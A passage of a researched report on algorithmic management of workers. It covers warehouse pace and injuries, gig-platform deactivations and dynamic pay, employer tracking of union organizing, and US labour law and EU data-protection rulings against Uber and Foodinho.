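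In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon stopped disciplining warehouse workers for working too slowly and gave them unlimited unpaid time off. An internal Amazon team, Project Soteria, concluded that both changes had reduced injuries. It estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off lowered the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 percent. The pandemic changed many other things in the warehouses at the same time, so the accuracy of these findings depends on how well the team separated the effects of the two policies from those of the other changes.

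Soteria asked to keep the changes while it continued its research. Senior leaders refused and asked for ideas that would reduce injuries without "negatively impacting rate/productivity". In 2022 the team proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before a robot brought each new container of goods to a worker.

A second internal team, Core AI, then reviewed Soteria's data and reported the opposite pattern. People who handled 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who handled 100. Core AI suggested that slower workers were more prone to injury because of their "frailty". But it had no data on workers' targets, and it acknowledged that some of the slower workers may have slowed down because they were already hurt.

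Core AI recommended against the trial of longer pauses, and Amazon did not run it. Adding the pauses only at randomly chosen workstations would have tested the effect of speed far better than either team's analysis of past records.

Another team, Project Elderwand, calculated that pickers should handle no more than 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift to limit back injuries. Pickers averaged 2,398, about 24 percent more. The team estimated that keeping to the limit would reduce the risk of muscle and joint disorders by 19 percent. Amazon says it tested forced breaks and found them ineffective.

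Amazon's strongest support comes from a case in Washington state, where regulators had cited it for hazardous conditions. After six weeks of testimony, a judge threw out the citations, ruling that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal. The ruling does not prove that the pace is safe. Together, the internal studies make it likely that pace causes some of the injuries, but nobody has reliably measured how many.

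Tracking data can also make the work safer. Amazon says its software now directs workers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5 percent and on the shoulder by 7 percent. In a 2021 trial at one warehouse, pickers who spent at least a quarter of their shift in another job had half as many muscle and joint disorders. Their average speed fell from 300 items an hour to 260, but rose above 300 by the end of the trial.

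### Losing access to an account

Ride-hailing and delivery companies usually treat their US workers as independent contractors. They end the relationship by deactivating a worker's account, often notifying the worker through the app. They do this most often because of low customer ratings, suspected fraud or failed identity checks.

Fraud software looks for unusual patterns, such as a phone whose location doesn't match the delivery or a courier whose customers keep asking for refunds. If fraud is rare, most of the people flagged by even an accurate program will be honest. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 drivers are cheating, and the software catches 90 percent of them but also flags 2 percent of the honest drivers. It will flag 900 cheats and 1,980 honest drivers, so more than two-thirds of the people flagged have done nothing wrong. If the company deactivates everyone flagged and waits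 for complaints, the honest drivers must prove their innocence while earning nothing.

Ratings have a different weakness, which is that couriers only partly control them. A customer may give a courier one star because the restaurant was slow, and customers' prejudices can influence the score without appearing in the data. The platform then applies its cut-off to the average rating.

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in England, lost access to his account in 2021 after the company told him that his selfies did not match his profile photo. He brought a discrimination claim with support from Britain's equality regulator and a drivers' union, and Uber settled it in 2024 before a tribunal decided it. Uber said that people also review the selfie checks, and denied that automated face verification was the reason he lost access.

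Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) draws on interviews with 95 platform workers in 13 states and a survey of 127 in Texas. Workers described being dismissed without an explanation or a meaningful way to challenge the decision. Human Rights Watch found that six of the seven companies it examined used algorithms with opaque rules to assign jobs and set pay. The survey can document such problems, but it can't show how common they are because the respondents were not a random sample. A later section covers Dutch court cases in which several drivers challenged their deactivation by Uber.

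Employees can lose their jobs through software errors too. The Senate staff found that Amazon had dismissed people on approved medical leave, often because its time-tracking systems had failed. An employee dismissed by mistake may at least have a personnel department to call, but some of these workers said they had lost access to theirs.

### How two people get different pay for the same job

Ride-hailing pay used to follow a formula based mainly on time and distance, so two drivers who made the same trip at the same time earned the same amount. A platform that sets pay separately for each trip can also vary it by driver. It can use its record of the offers each driver accepted and refused to estimate how likely that driver is to accept a given amount.

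In an invented example, a passenger pays £20 for a trip. The platform's expected income from offering the trip to a driver is the chance that the driver accepts, multiplied by what is left of the £20 after paying the driver.

| Pay offered | Chance that driver A accepts | Platform's expected income | Chance that driver B accepts | Platform's expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 90% | £9.00 | 30% | £3.00 |
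| £12 | 95% | £7.60 | 80% | £6.40 |
| £14 | 98% | £5.88 | 95% | £5.70 |

The platform does best by offering A £10 and B £12. If each makes 20 such trips a day, A earns £40 a day less for the same work. The software can set these offers without data on why A accepts low ones. A may have rent due or may dislike waiting. A real platform would also have to account for other drivers nearby and the risk that the passenger gives up.

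In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), based on years of research among ride-hailing drivers in California, the legal scholar Veena Dubal argues that companies use detailed data to pay people different and constantly changing amounts for broadly similar work. She calls this practice algorithmic wage discrimination. The differences need not follow race or sex, so discrimination law may not cover them. Dubal's main objection is that workers can no longer predict what an hour of work will earn and may not earn more by working harder, which she compares to gambling.

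The case for variable pay is that it can draw drivers to where passengers are waiting and compensate them for trips that are less pleasant or end far from the next one. Those reasons justify paying more for a particular trip, whoever drives it, but not offering one driver less than another for the same trip. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether companies adjust pay to the trip or to the driver.

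Uber has denied that it personalizes drivers' fares. Its chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. That could mean sending long trips to drivers who like them, at the same price any driver would get, or the arrangement in the table.

### Uber drivers' pay before and after dynamic pricing

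Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and, according to drivers, across the rest of the UK by that summer. Until then it had taken a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25 percent. Afterwards the passenger's price and the driver's pay could vary separately.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compared pay before and after the change, using data on 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers. The researchers, based at Oxford, worked with Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers. The drivers used their right under data-protection law to demand their records from Uber, which let the researchers see fares that the app no longer showed to drivers.

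| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including time waiting for a trip | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs such as fuel and insurance. Pay fell by 14 percent if waiting counts as work and by 3 percent if it doesn't, so most of the loss came from longer waits. Drivers' waiting time costs Uber almost nothing, so it has little reason to limit the number of drivers on the road.

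Of the 114 drivers with records covering both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before it. The better-paid group tended to accept slightly more of the trips it was offered, the opposite of what one would expect from the invented example. Binns and colleagues could not compare offers made to different drivers for the same trip, so their results show that pay became more unequal but do not show that Uber set it individually for each driver.

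An Uber spokesman had said that the company's share of fares "remained stable for many years" when averaged over a week. The study partly supports this, since the mean share was still 25 percent. Uber took more than half of some fares and lost money on other trips, which roughly balanced out. But its share was larger on expensive trips, so drivers gained less than they used to when passengers paid more.

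To test whether pay had become unpredictable, the researchers also trained a statistical model on one year's trips and measured how well it predicted pay in the next. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022. One trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023, when dynamic pricing arrived, but one trained on 2023 scored 0.89 for 2024. Pay under the new system therefore followed patterns that a model could learn from thousands of pooled trips, with more than 60 details about each. A single driver has much less data, and what experienced drivers knew about the old system stopped being useful.

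The volunteers may have been unhappier with Uber than most of its 100,000 or so UK drivers. The number of drivers, passenger demand and traffic also changed during the study. Binns and colleagues accept that they cannot tell how much of the fall in pay came from dynamic pricing, although the variable shares result directly from it.

In the United States, *FairFare* (2025) collected data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers between 2017 and 2024. Passengers paid an average of $24.71, and the platforms kept 30 percent. That share is close to the median in the British study, but the sample of drivers is very small and the rides cover several pricing systems.

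Drivers' expenses can take much of what remains. Texas platform workers in the Human Rights Watch survey made a median of $5.12 an hour, including tips, after subtracting expenses and benefits, according to an article in OtherWords. The federal minimum wage is $7.25, but it doesn't apply to independent contractors.

### Nurses on apps and in call centres

Hospitals and nursing homes now use staffing apps with similar methods to fill single shifts. For the Roosevelt Institute's *Uber for Nursing* (2024), Katie Wells and Funda Ustek Spilda interviewed 29 nurses and nursing assistants who used such apps to find work. Some had to bid against each other for shifts, and the lowest hourly rate was most likely to win. Cancelling a shift, even because of illness, could lower a worker's rating and make it harder to get another shift.

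When nursing assistants bid for shifts, two on the same ward can earn different amounts because one was more desperate for work, even if no software predicted that desperation. Critics have alleged that some apps use data on nurses' debts to judge how little they will accept. Interviews with nurses can't confirm this, because they don't see the data behind an offer. The apps promote themselves as a way for nurses to choose their own hours and name their own price, which can be an advantage for someone with children or a second job.

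The health-care company Kaiser Permanente employs nurses to advise patients by telephone. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026), seven current and former nurses said nurses who spent more than 15 minutes on a call routinely faced criticism or a performance meeting. They said call time counted towards their monthly scores and software made daily predictions about whether they were being unproductive. Kaiser has also used AI to rate nurses' empathy and tone of voice.

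A nurse who ends a call early may miss a symptom that the patient would have mentioned later. But a long call keeps the next patient waiting, so a time limit isn't necessarily bad for patients overall. Kaiser could test this by comparing how often patients needed emergency care after calls with and without time pressure. The nurses' accounts are evidence of how they experienced the system, but they don't measure harm to patients.

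Kaiser says it uses AI with patient safety in mind and does not assess performance by "average handle time". The nurses' monthly score sheets could show which account is right. The story appeared as the nurses' union was beginning contract talks in which AI was likely to be an issue, so both sides had a reason to make their case in public.

### What surveys say about stress and injury

Most research on the wider effects of algorithmic management relies on surveys. The managers in the OECD survey generally thought the tools improved their decisions. But about 28 percent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 percent said the tools did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health.

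The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed American workers for a 2024 Washington Center for Equitable Growth study. About two-thirds reported some form of electronic monitoring. Those who were monitored more intensively were more likely to report anxiety, injuries and working at unsafe speeds.

These are correlations, and the type of job could explain them. Suppose 1,000 people work in warehouses, where 20 percent get injured each year, and 1,000 work in offices, where 5 percent do. Suppose also that employers monitor 80 percent of the warehouse workers and 20 percent of the office workers, and that monitoring has no effect on injuries.

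| | Warehouse workers injured | Office workers injured | Overall injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 monitored workers | 160 of 800 | 10 of 200 | 17% |
| 1,000 unmonitored workers | 40 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 8% |

Monitored workers get injured about twice as often as unmonitored workers, but only because employers monitor more of the dangerous jobs. Researchers can compare people in the same occupation, but two warehouses can still differ in ways a survey misses. Stressed workers may also be more likely to notice monitoring, and an employer may install it because a site already has problems.

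Studies that follow the same workplaces before and after they install the software avoid some of these difficulties. *Cleaning House* (2015), by Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee, examined 392 American restaurants that installed software to alert managers to suspected theft by staff. Identifiable theft fell by 22 percent and revenue rose by about 7 percent, far more than the theft had cost. The paper concluded that employees put more effort into selling once stealing became harder. The software set no quotas, and the study did not measure stress or injuries.

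## Detecting and countering union organizing

The data an employer collects to measure work can also help it find out who is organizing a union. Door badge and staff chat records can show where people went and whom they talked to. The employer can also use its scheduling app to send workers arguments against a union. Counter-organizing, an employer's efforts to stop workers from forming or strengthening a union, is much older than AI, and most of it still doesn't require AI.

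### Monitoring, separating, messaging and replacing workers

*Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines how three employers used technology during union campaigns. It draws on 142 documents: 58 on Amazon, 54 on Starbucks and 30 on graduate workers at Boston University. These include news reports, legal filings, leaked company papers and organizers' accounts. The paper identifies four tactics that all three employers used: monitoring workers, keeping them apart, flooding them with anti-union messages and replacing strikers.

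The study can't show how common these tactics are, because the researchers chose campaigns in which technology had already attracted attention. They also decided not to seek out employers' statements, which they say often contradict workers' accounts. Reiber helped organize the Boston University union, and some of the documents quote Reiber or were written by Reiber.

Monitoring can be as simple as reading social media. According to labour-board documents, Starbucks' media relations department tracked likes, shares and comments on posts about the union. Boston University relied on self-reports during a strike by graduate workers, who had to state in an online form each week that they had worked or lose their pay. The university needed to know whom to pay, but it could also use the forms to see how strong the strike was in each department.

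Employers can keep workers apart by changing where or when they work. In Seattle, Starbucks moved staff among three shops after workers at one of them petitioned for a union election, a move that could dilute support for the union. Scheduling software makes this easier, but a manager could also do it by hand.

The evidence about Amazon's cameras is more ambiguous. Reiber and colleagues cite reports that Amazon hindered organizing with an AI camera system introduced to keep warehouse workers apart during the pandemic. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) describes how Amazon used computer vision to check compliance with social-distancing rules. Amazon had an obvious health reason to keep people apart in 2020, so the cameras alone are weak evidence that it wanted to stop them from organizing. A worker's claim that managers separated people they suspected of organizing is more direct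 evidence, but it is one person's account.

Flooding workers with messages works best through a channel they can't ignore, such as an app they have to open for shift changes, rather than through leaflets they can throw away. Starbucks sent mass texts against the union, and Boston University's provost emailed the whole university community.

Software can also reduce the effect of a strike. When workers at eight Amazon sites walked out during the 2024 holiday season, the company said that it could shift orders to other sites and that packages would not be late. The New York Times reported that Amazon also brought in drivers through Flex, its app for people who deliver packages in their own cars. Boston University locked some striking instructors out of their course websites, which held the materials and grades a replacement would need.

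A leaked email from Boston University administrators suggested using generative AI to give feedback on assignments. The university denied that it intended to replace strikers with AI, and the researchers found no evidence that it did.

### The Whole Foods heat map

In 2020 Business Insider reported that the grocery chain Whole Foods, which Amazon owns, scored each of its 510 stores on the risk that staff would unionize and displayed the scores on an interactive map. The report drew on internal documents and at least five people who knew about the system, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon’s Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts*.

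The heat map Whole Foods reportedly used to track its stores drew on more than two dozen measures, grouped as "external risks", "store risks" and "team member sentiment". External risks included local unemployment, poverty and the distance to a union office. The Verge's *Whole Foods is Reportedly Using a Heat Map to Track Stores* (2020) also lists the size of local union membership. Other measures included staff turnover, racial diversity, safety violations and calls to a human-resources tip line.

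According to a statement on the map, the map would help the company send resources to stores and address "challenges before they become problematic". The reports don't establish whether those resources were better managers or anti-union consultants. According to Moguldom, Whole Foods said that it recognized employees' right to decide about a union, but that most preferred a direct relationship with the company. Five senators objected in a letter from Senator Schatz's office (2020) that counting tip-line calls defeated the purpose of a safe place to report problems.

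Whole Foods had little evidence to check these scores against. None of its stores unionized under Amazon's ownership until January 2025, when a Philadelphia store did so with about 57 percent of the vote (Fortune, 2025). If a high-scoring store stayed non-union, the company could not easily tell whether it had prevented a campaign or the store had never been at risk.

Scores for whole stores can also mislead managers about individuals. According to Thalen, in *Whole Foods using ‘heat map tool’ to track potential unionization at stores*, the company's data suggested that less diverse stores were more likely to unionize. An invented example with two stores of 100 workers shows why that says little about who supports a union:

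| Workers who support a union | Less diverse store | More diverse store |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group A | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Ethnic group B | 16 of 20 (80%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Everyone | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

In both stores, members of group B are more than twice as likely as members of group A to support the union. But the less diverse store has more union supporters and is mostly group A, so a manager might suspect group A. Anyone who used the store's score to decide whom to watch would watch the wrong people. The difference between the stores could come from something else, such as a bad manager at the less diverse one.

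Some consultants have assessed individual workers instead. The white paper *Who's Got the Power?*, by Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji of EPIC and the National Institute for Workers' Rights, cites a 2021 report on files that IRI Consultants compiled about hospital workers. The files covered personality, finances, family and health, and the consultants used them to score how likely each worker was to support a union. Scoring individuals avoids the problem in the table, but it invades privacy far more and can still be wrong.

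### Amazon's campaign in Bessemer

*Weaponizing the Workplace* (Wiggin, 2025) is the most detailed study of algorithmic management during a union campaign. It covers the first large union election at an Amazon warehouse, held in early 2021 in Bessemer, Alabama. Wiggin interviewed 42 Amazon workers and obtained legal documents through a freedom-of-information request.

Amazon used its existing systems to counter union organizing, according to a summary of the study by Boguslaw (2025). The devices that directed people's work also displayed anti-union messages and questions that workers believed were meant to gauge their support for the union. At compulsory anti-union meetings, staff scanned workers to check their efficiency and disciplinary records. The app that workers needed for their shifts and pay records sent more messages, some in the middle of the night, according to one worker.

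Amazon also enforced quotas less strictly, stopped automatically dismissing people who missed them and sent human-resources managers onto the warehouse floor to deal with complaints. Wiggin calls this "algorithmic slack-cutting". When software applies the rules, a company can relax them quickly for thousands of people and tighten them again after the vote.

Workers benefit from looser quotas while they last. A company may also have other reasons to relax enforcement, as Amazon did early in the pandemic. Comparing disciplinary records from Bessemer with those from a similar warehouse without a union campaign would show how much of the change was due to the vote.

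The study also describes an Amazon programme that monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them nominally private, for posts about complaints, strikes and protests. Wiggin argues that algorithmic management helped drive workers to these groups, where they discussed grievances and how to get around tracking at work.

The union lost by 1,798 votes to 738, with 5,867 workers eligible. Boguslaw writes that this proves Amazon's system of surveillance and discipline was "highly effective", but a vote count can't show how many people the system influenced. Some workers may have opposed the union anyway, perhaps because they valued the jobs in a town that had lost much of its steel industry. Employers' technology may make organizing harder, but workers at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse in New York still voted for a union in 2022, and Starbucks workers had unionized about 550 stores by the time Reiber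 and colleagues wrote.

The labour board ordered a second Bessemer election, largely because Amazon had a mailbox installed outside the warehouse, which could make the company appear to control the voting. The union lost again in 2022, both sides contested the result, and officials ordered a third vote. In 2020, before the first Bessemer vote, Amazon told Recode that it respected employees' right to choose whether to join a union, without fear of retaliation, and that it valued daily conversations with them.

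### Where the 14 and 32 percent figures come from

Frerick and colleagues write that workers were electronically surveilled in 14 percent of union elections in 1999 and 32 percent in 2021. They cite Bronfenbrenner (2022), *Testimony before the United States House Committee on Education and Labor*, but the original figures measure something broader.

The 14 and 32 percent figures, for 1999–2003 and 2016–2021, cover all types of surveillance. Electronic surveillance, such as tracking key cards, phones or computer log-ins, occurred in 11 percent of elections in the later period. Bronfenbrenner counts cameras (18 percent) and social-media monitoring (13 percent) separately. The testimony doesn't show how much electronic surveillance grew, because it gives no equivalent figure for the earlier period.

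The later figures are preliminary results from a survey of 286 lead union organizers, 47 percent of those contacted. Organizers may miss covert monitoring, as Bronfenbrenner points out, but they may also suspect monitoring that did not happen. Only the later results break surveillance down by type. If the later survey asked about each type by name, that could have prompted organizers to report more surveillance.

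The survey also shows how often unions won when employers used particular tactics:

| What the employer did, 2016–2021 | Share of elections | Union won when the employer did this | Union won when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any surveillance | 32% | 59% | 73% |
| Electronic surveillance | 11% | 61% | 69% |
| Compulsory anti-union meetings | 75% | 61% | 90% |
| Emails to workers | 38% | 72% | 67% |
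| Texts to workers | 16% | 76% | 67% |

Unions won slightly more often when employers sent emails or texts, so the table does not support the idea that digital messages are especially effective. Compulsory meetings, which need no technology, were more common and were associated with the largest drop in union wins. These are correlations, and employers that strongly oppose a union tend to use many tactics at once.

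Other tactics became less common as surveillance increased. Employers fired union activists in 34 percent of elections in the earlier period and 14 percent in the later one. Bronfenbrenner attributes the general decline in harsh tactics partly to unions choosing employers that were less likely to fight them.

### Which systems use AI

Reports on this subject often describe ordinary software as AI, or treat a plan as a finished system. For example, Boguslaw calls Amazon's geoSPatial Operating Console, or SPOC, an artificial-intelligence platform. But Recode, which saw a February 2020 memo about it, describes a request for staff and money to combine about 40 data sets and map them. Around half of the data sets concerned unions or employee issues such as overtime and safety incidents, and others covered crime and weather. Amazon said the programme monitored all kinds of external events that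 affect employees' safety and did not single out unions.

| System | Technology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Foods heat map | Risk scores; the reports don't explain how the company calculated them | Leaked documents and people who knew about the tool described it in use |
| Amazon's messages in Bessemer | Ordinary app notifications and displays | Workers described receiving them |
| Starbucks' tracking of union posts | Staff monitoring social media | Labour-board documents |
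| Amazon's SPOC | Data mapping | A memo asking for funding |
| Word filter for an Amazon staff chat app | A list of banned words, including "union" and "pay raise" | Leaked plans from 2022 |
| Amazon's tracking wristband | Location sensors | A patent, which does not show that Amazon used it |
| Perceptyx's predictions of union risk | AI and analysis of staff surveys | Mostly the vendor's own description |

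Perceptyx sells "employee listening" software and has said it holds "hundreds of data points" on any worker. Frerick and colleagues write that the software can predict which locations, teams and individuals are more likely to organize. An employer might use it only to reduce turnover. A vendor's description is also not evidence that the predictions are accurate.

The white paper's list of "algorithmic unionbusting" also mixes very different things. Seven of its 28 entries come from one 2024 news story about an AI tool that gauges the mood of employees' messages at companies including Walmart and Delta. According to these entries, the software could identify individual employees, but none describes an employer using it against a union. Another entry is about Microsoft searching a Hotmail account in 2012 to find someone who had leaked information.

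The list's clearest example of AI replacing unionized workers comes from the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity. In 2023, after its helpline workers unionized, the charity closed the helpline and directed people to a chatbot. It said the chatbot was a separate programme, not a replacement, and took it offline within months, after it gave harmful dieting advice.

### Why employers monitor

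Employers have ordinary reasons to collect most of this data. Frerick and colleagues, who want much tighter limits on monitoring, list the usual ones: ensuring safety and security, preventing theft, satisfying customers, measuring performance and reducing turnover. Some of these reasons are sound, as the restaurants that monitored staff for theft found.

A former Amazon manager told Recode that SPOC could help the company reroute orders during a storm so that warehouse workers could stay home. The manager also thought SPOC was partly a way to avoid unions, since it could include data on the strength of local unions. The same rerouting lets Amazon keep delivering during a strike.

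A company may also legitimately want to know why its staff are unhappy. Workers benefit if it responds to high turnover and many safety complaints by replacing a dangerous machine, even if it does so to discourage a union, but they are worse off if it responds by finding out who complained.

### What US law forbids

The National Labor Relations Act protects even two warehouse workers comparing their wages with no union involved. The act does not mention surveillance, so the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, has developed rules for it case by case.

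An employer may not spy on union organizing. The board generally looks for monitoring that is out of the ordinary. Frerick and colleagues give examples from past cases in which managers watched workers through binoculars, photographed them in response to union activity, posted guards where there had been none, or began sitting with workers during their breaks. A supervisor who happens to see workers handing out leaflets at the entrance has not broken the law.

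Creating the impression of spying is also illegal, because people who think they are being watched may stop organizing. In a 1996 case involving a video camera, it made no difference whether the camera had a tape in it. A manager who falsely tells staff that the company reads their union group chat could therefore break the law.

Employers may not retaliate by dismissing someone, cutting their hours or raising their quota. The worker must show that they took part in protected activity, that the employer knew about it, and that hostility towards it contributed to the punishment. The employer can still win by proving it would have done the same anyway.

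Much counter-organizing is legal, however. Employers may argue against a union as long as they don't threaten workers or promise them benefits. They can generally hire replacements for strikers, and can keep them permanently if the strike is over pay or conditions rather than the employer's own violations of the act. Easing quotas could be illegal if done to influence a union vote, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1964 that employers may not grant benefits for that purpose.

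Employers may keep using monitoring they set up before the organizing began, but may not redirect it at union supporters. A company that installed cameras everywhere years ago is therefore legally safer than one that installs its first camera during a campaign. Frerick and colleagues argue that this rule encourages employers to monitor early and widely.

How the law applies to union-risk scores is less clear. Wilma Liebman, a former chair of the board, told Recode that simply compiling the data in the SPOC memo was unlikely to be illegal. She said legal problems could arise once employees learned that the company was watching union activity.

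### Why violations are hard to prove

Federal law doesn't generally require employers to tell workers how they monitor them. A worker who doesn't know that the company read a message can hardly prove that the company knew about their organizing. The employer can also store what it learns and act months later, when the connection is less obvious.

Detailed tracking makes it easier for an employer to find an excuse to discipline union organizers. Suppose 200 warehouse workers exceed the limit on idle time in one month, and ten of them are organizers. Managers warn six of the ten organizers (60 percent) and 19 of the other 190 workers (10 percent). Every warning is accurate, and an organizer who sees only their own can't discover the pattern. If the board's investigators obtain the full records, the tracking data could be the best evidence against the employer.

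Software could also hinder organizing unintentionally. A scheduling program that minimizes overlap between shifts would give workers fewer chances to talk. The workers would struggle to prove a violation, because the program treats everyone the same and they can't see how it works.

Consultants are hard to trace as well. Frerick and colleagues cite an estimate that US employers spend about $1.7 billion a year on consultants and law firms to avoid unions. A 1959 law requires employers and consultants to report agreements to persuade workers about unions, and the reports must describe any surveillance. But the law exempts consultants who only advise the employer. In 2016 the Labor Department estimated that narrowing this exemption would increase consultants' reports from 387 to 4,194.

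### Weak penalties and the withdrawn memo

The board can order an employer to stop, post a notice, rerun an election or rehire a worker, but the act provides no fines for spying or retaliation. A dismissed worker generally receives back pay minus what they earned elsewhere. Someone who earned $800 a week might be out of work for five weeks, take a job paying $700 a week, and win reinstatement two years after the dismissal. Their back pay would be $13,900. UnityPoint, an Iowa hospital employer, spent at least $20,600 a day on consultants during a recent union campaign, according to Frerick and colleagues.

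A remedy that arrives after two years may also be too late to help the campaign, since other workers will have seen the organizer lose their job. Bronfenbrenner told Congress that the board had neither the funding nor the powers to curb illegal behaviour. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed a board member, leaving too few members to decide cases for most of that year.

In October 2022 the board's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, issued a memo proposing that the board presume electronic monitoring and algorithmic management illegal if they tended to interfere with workers' rights to organize. The employer would then have had to show a legitimate business need that it could not meet in a less intrusive way. Even if it succeeded, it would normally have had to tell workers which technologies it used, why, and what it did with the data.

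This would have eased the problem of proof by making the employer explain its system before the worker had to prove a motive. But the general counsel brings cases and the board decides them, so the memo was a proposal, not a binding rule. The general counsel's office withdrew it in February 2025, after Trump took office. The older bans on retaliation, spying and creating the impression of spying remain in force.

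Frerick and colleagues suggest that workers could also use the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law behind the case against Eightfold. If a consultant or vendor sold an employer a report rating how likely a worker was to organize, and the employer used it to dismiss or demote that worker, the report might count as a consumer report. The law's rules on getting the worker's permission and providing a copy of the report would then apply. But many workers may have given permission when they were hired, and few would know such a report existed.

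## Laws on automated management

Suppose a conveyor belt jams for 40 minutes, the tracking software records a warehouse picker as idle, and her employer dismisses her. Four kinds of remedy could help her, depending on where she works.

| Remedy | What it could do for the picker | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision | Someone who can overrule the software has to look at her case | EU; California |
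| Access to data and reasons | She can check the idle-time record against the time of the jam | EU; partly in California |
| Limits on quotas | Her target has to leave time for breaks, though the jam may still count against her | California, New York and a few other states |
| Bargaining | Her union can contest the dismissal or negotiate what counts as idle time | Unionized workplaces |

### When a decision is solely automated

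The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision, give their side and have a human intervene.

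On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued the most detailed rulings on what this means for workers, in three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Four of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software had flagged the drivers using dozens of rules and that two employees had then examined other facts before confirming the decision.

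The court held that three of the four decisions were solely automated anyway. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those three drivers. Uber had not shown that its risk team in Kraków did much more than symbolic work, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account.

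Under this test, a company has to show that a person could have changed the outcome and considered doing so. An internal protocol telling staff to check the facts isn't enough. But the test doesn't measure how good the review was. An interviewer with automation bias may listen to the driver and still defer to the software.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it to decide whether to sign or end a contract. Article 22 may therefore still apply when an employer relies heavily on a vendor's score to dismiss someone, even if a manager signs the dismissal.

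### What Uber and Ola had to disclose

The drivers also wanted to know how the software matched them with passengers, priced trips and estimated how likely they were to commit fraud. Ola gave each driver a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for their data and for meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

The court granted most of these requests. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the companies had to disclose which factors the software used and their weight at an aggregate level. The explanation had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. For example, a driver who learned that a mismatch between the phone's location and the route counted heavily could show that the phone was faulty.

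Uber argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. The concern about evasion is reasonable for exact thresholds, since a cheat who knew them could stay just below. The court said Uber's argument didn't justify withholding everything.

Uber did not immediately give the drivers their information after they won the case. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

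The right to an explanation also has a large gap, because the Amsterdam court limited it to solely automated decisions. The driver whom Uber had interviewed therefore lost the claim for information too. Metikoš objects that software can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision, and notes that Austria's data-protection authority ordered an explanation in such a case in 2020. Under the Dutch court's interpretation, a company that adds real human review may no longer have to explain its software.

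### The fines on Uber and Foodinho

Regulators can enforce the GDPR without waiting for workers to sue. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions made between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, described a "complete absence of human intervention".

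Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and leaves out the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which also cost drivers income. The Dutch authority says Uber has since stopped the violations.

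Italy's data-protection authority has applied Article 22 to software that distributes work. Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, gave couriers an "excellence score" that determined who could book shifts first. A courier with a low score could lose most of the good hours without losing their account. In 2021 the authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million. It found that the company had not adequately explained the system, ensured that its results were accurate and fair, or given couriers a way to reach a person and contest a decision. Foodinho challenged the fine in court.

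The authority fined Foodinho another €5 million in November 2024. It had begun investigating after Sebastian Galassi, a courier, died in a crash while making a delivery in Florence in 2022 and the company then sent him an automatic message that his account had been deactivated. The authority again found unlawful automated decisions, and it found that the app had tracked couriers' locations when they were not working. It ordered Foodinho to stop using facial recognition to check couriers' identity.

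### What the Platform Work Directive adds

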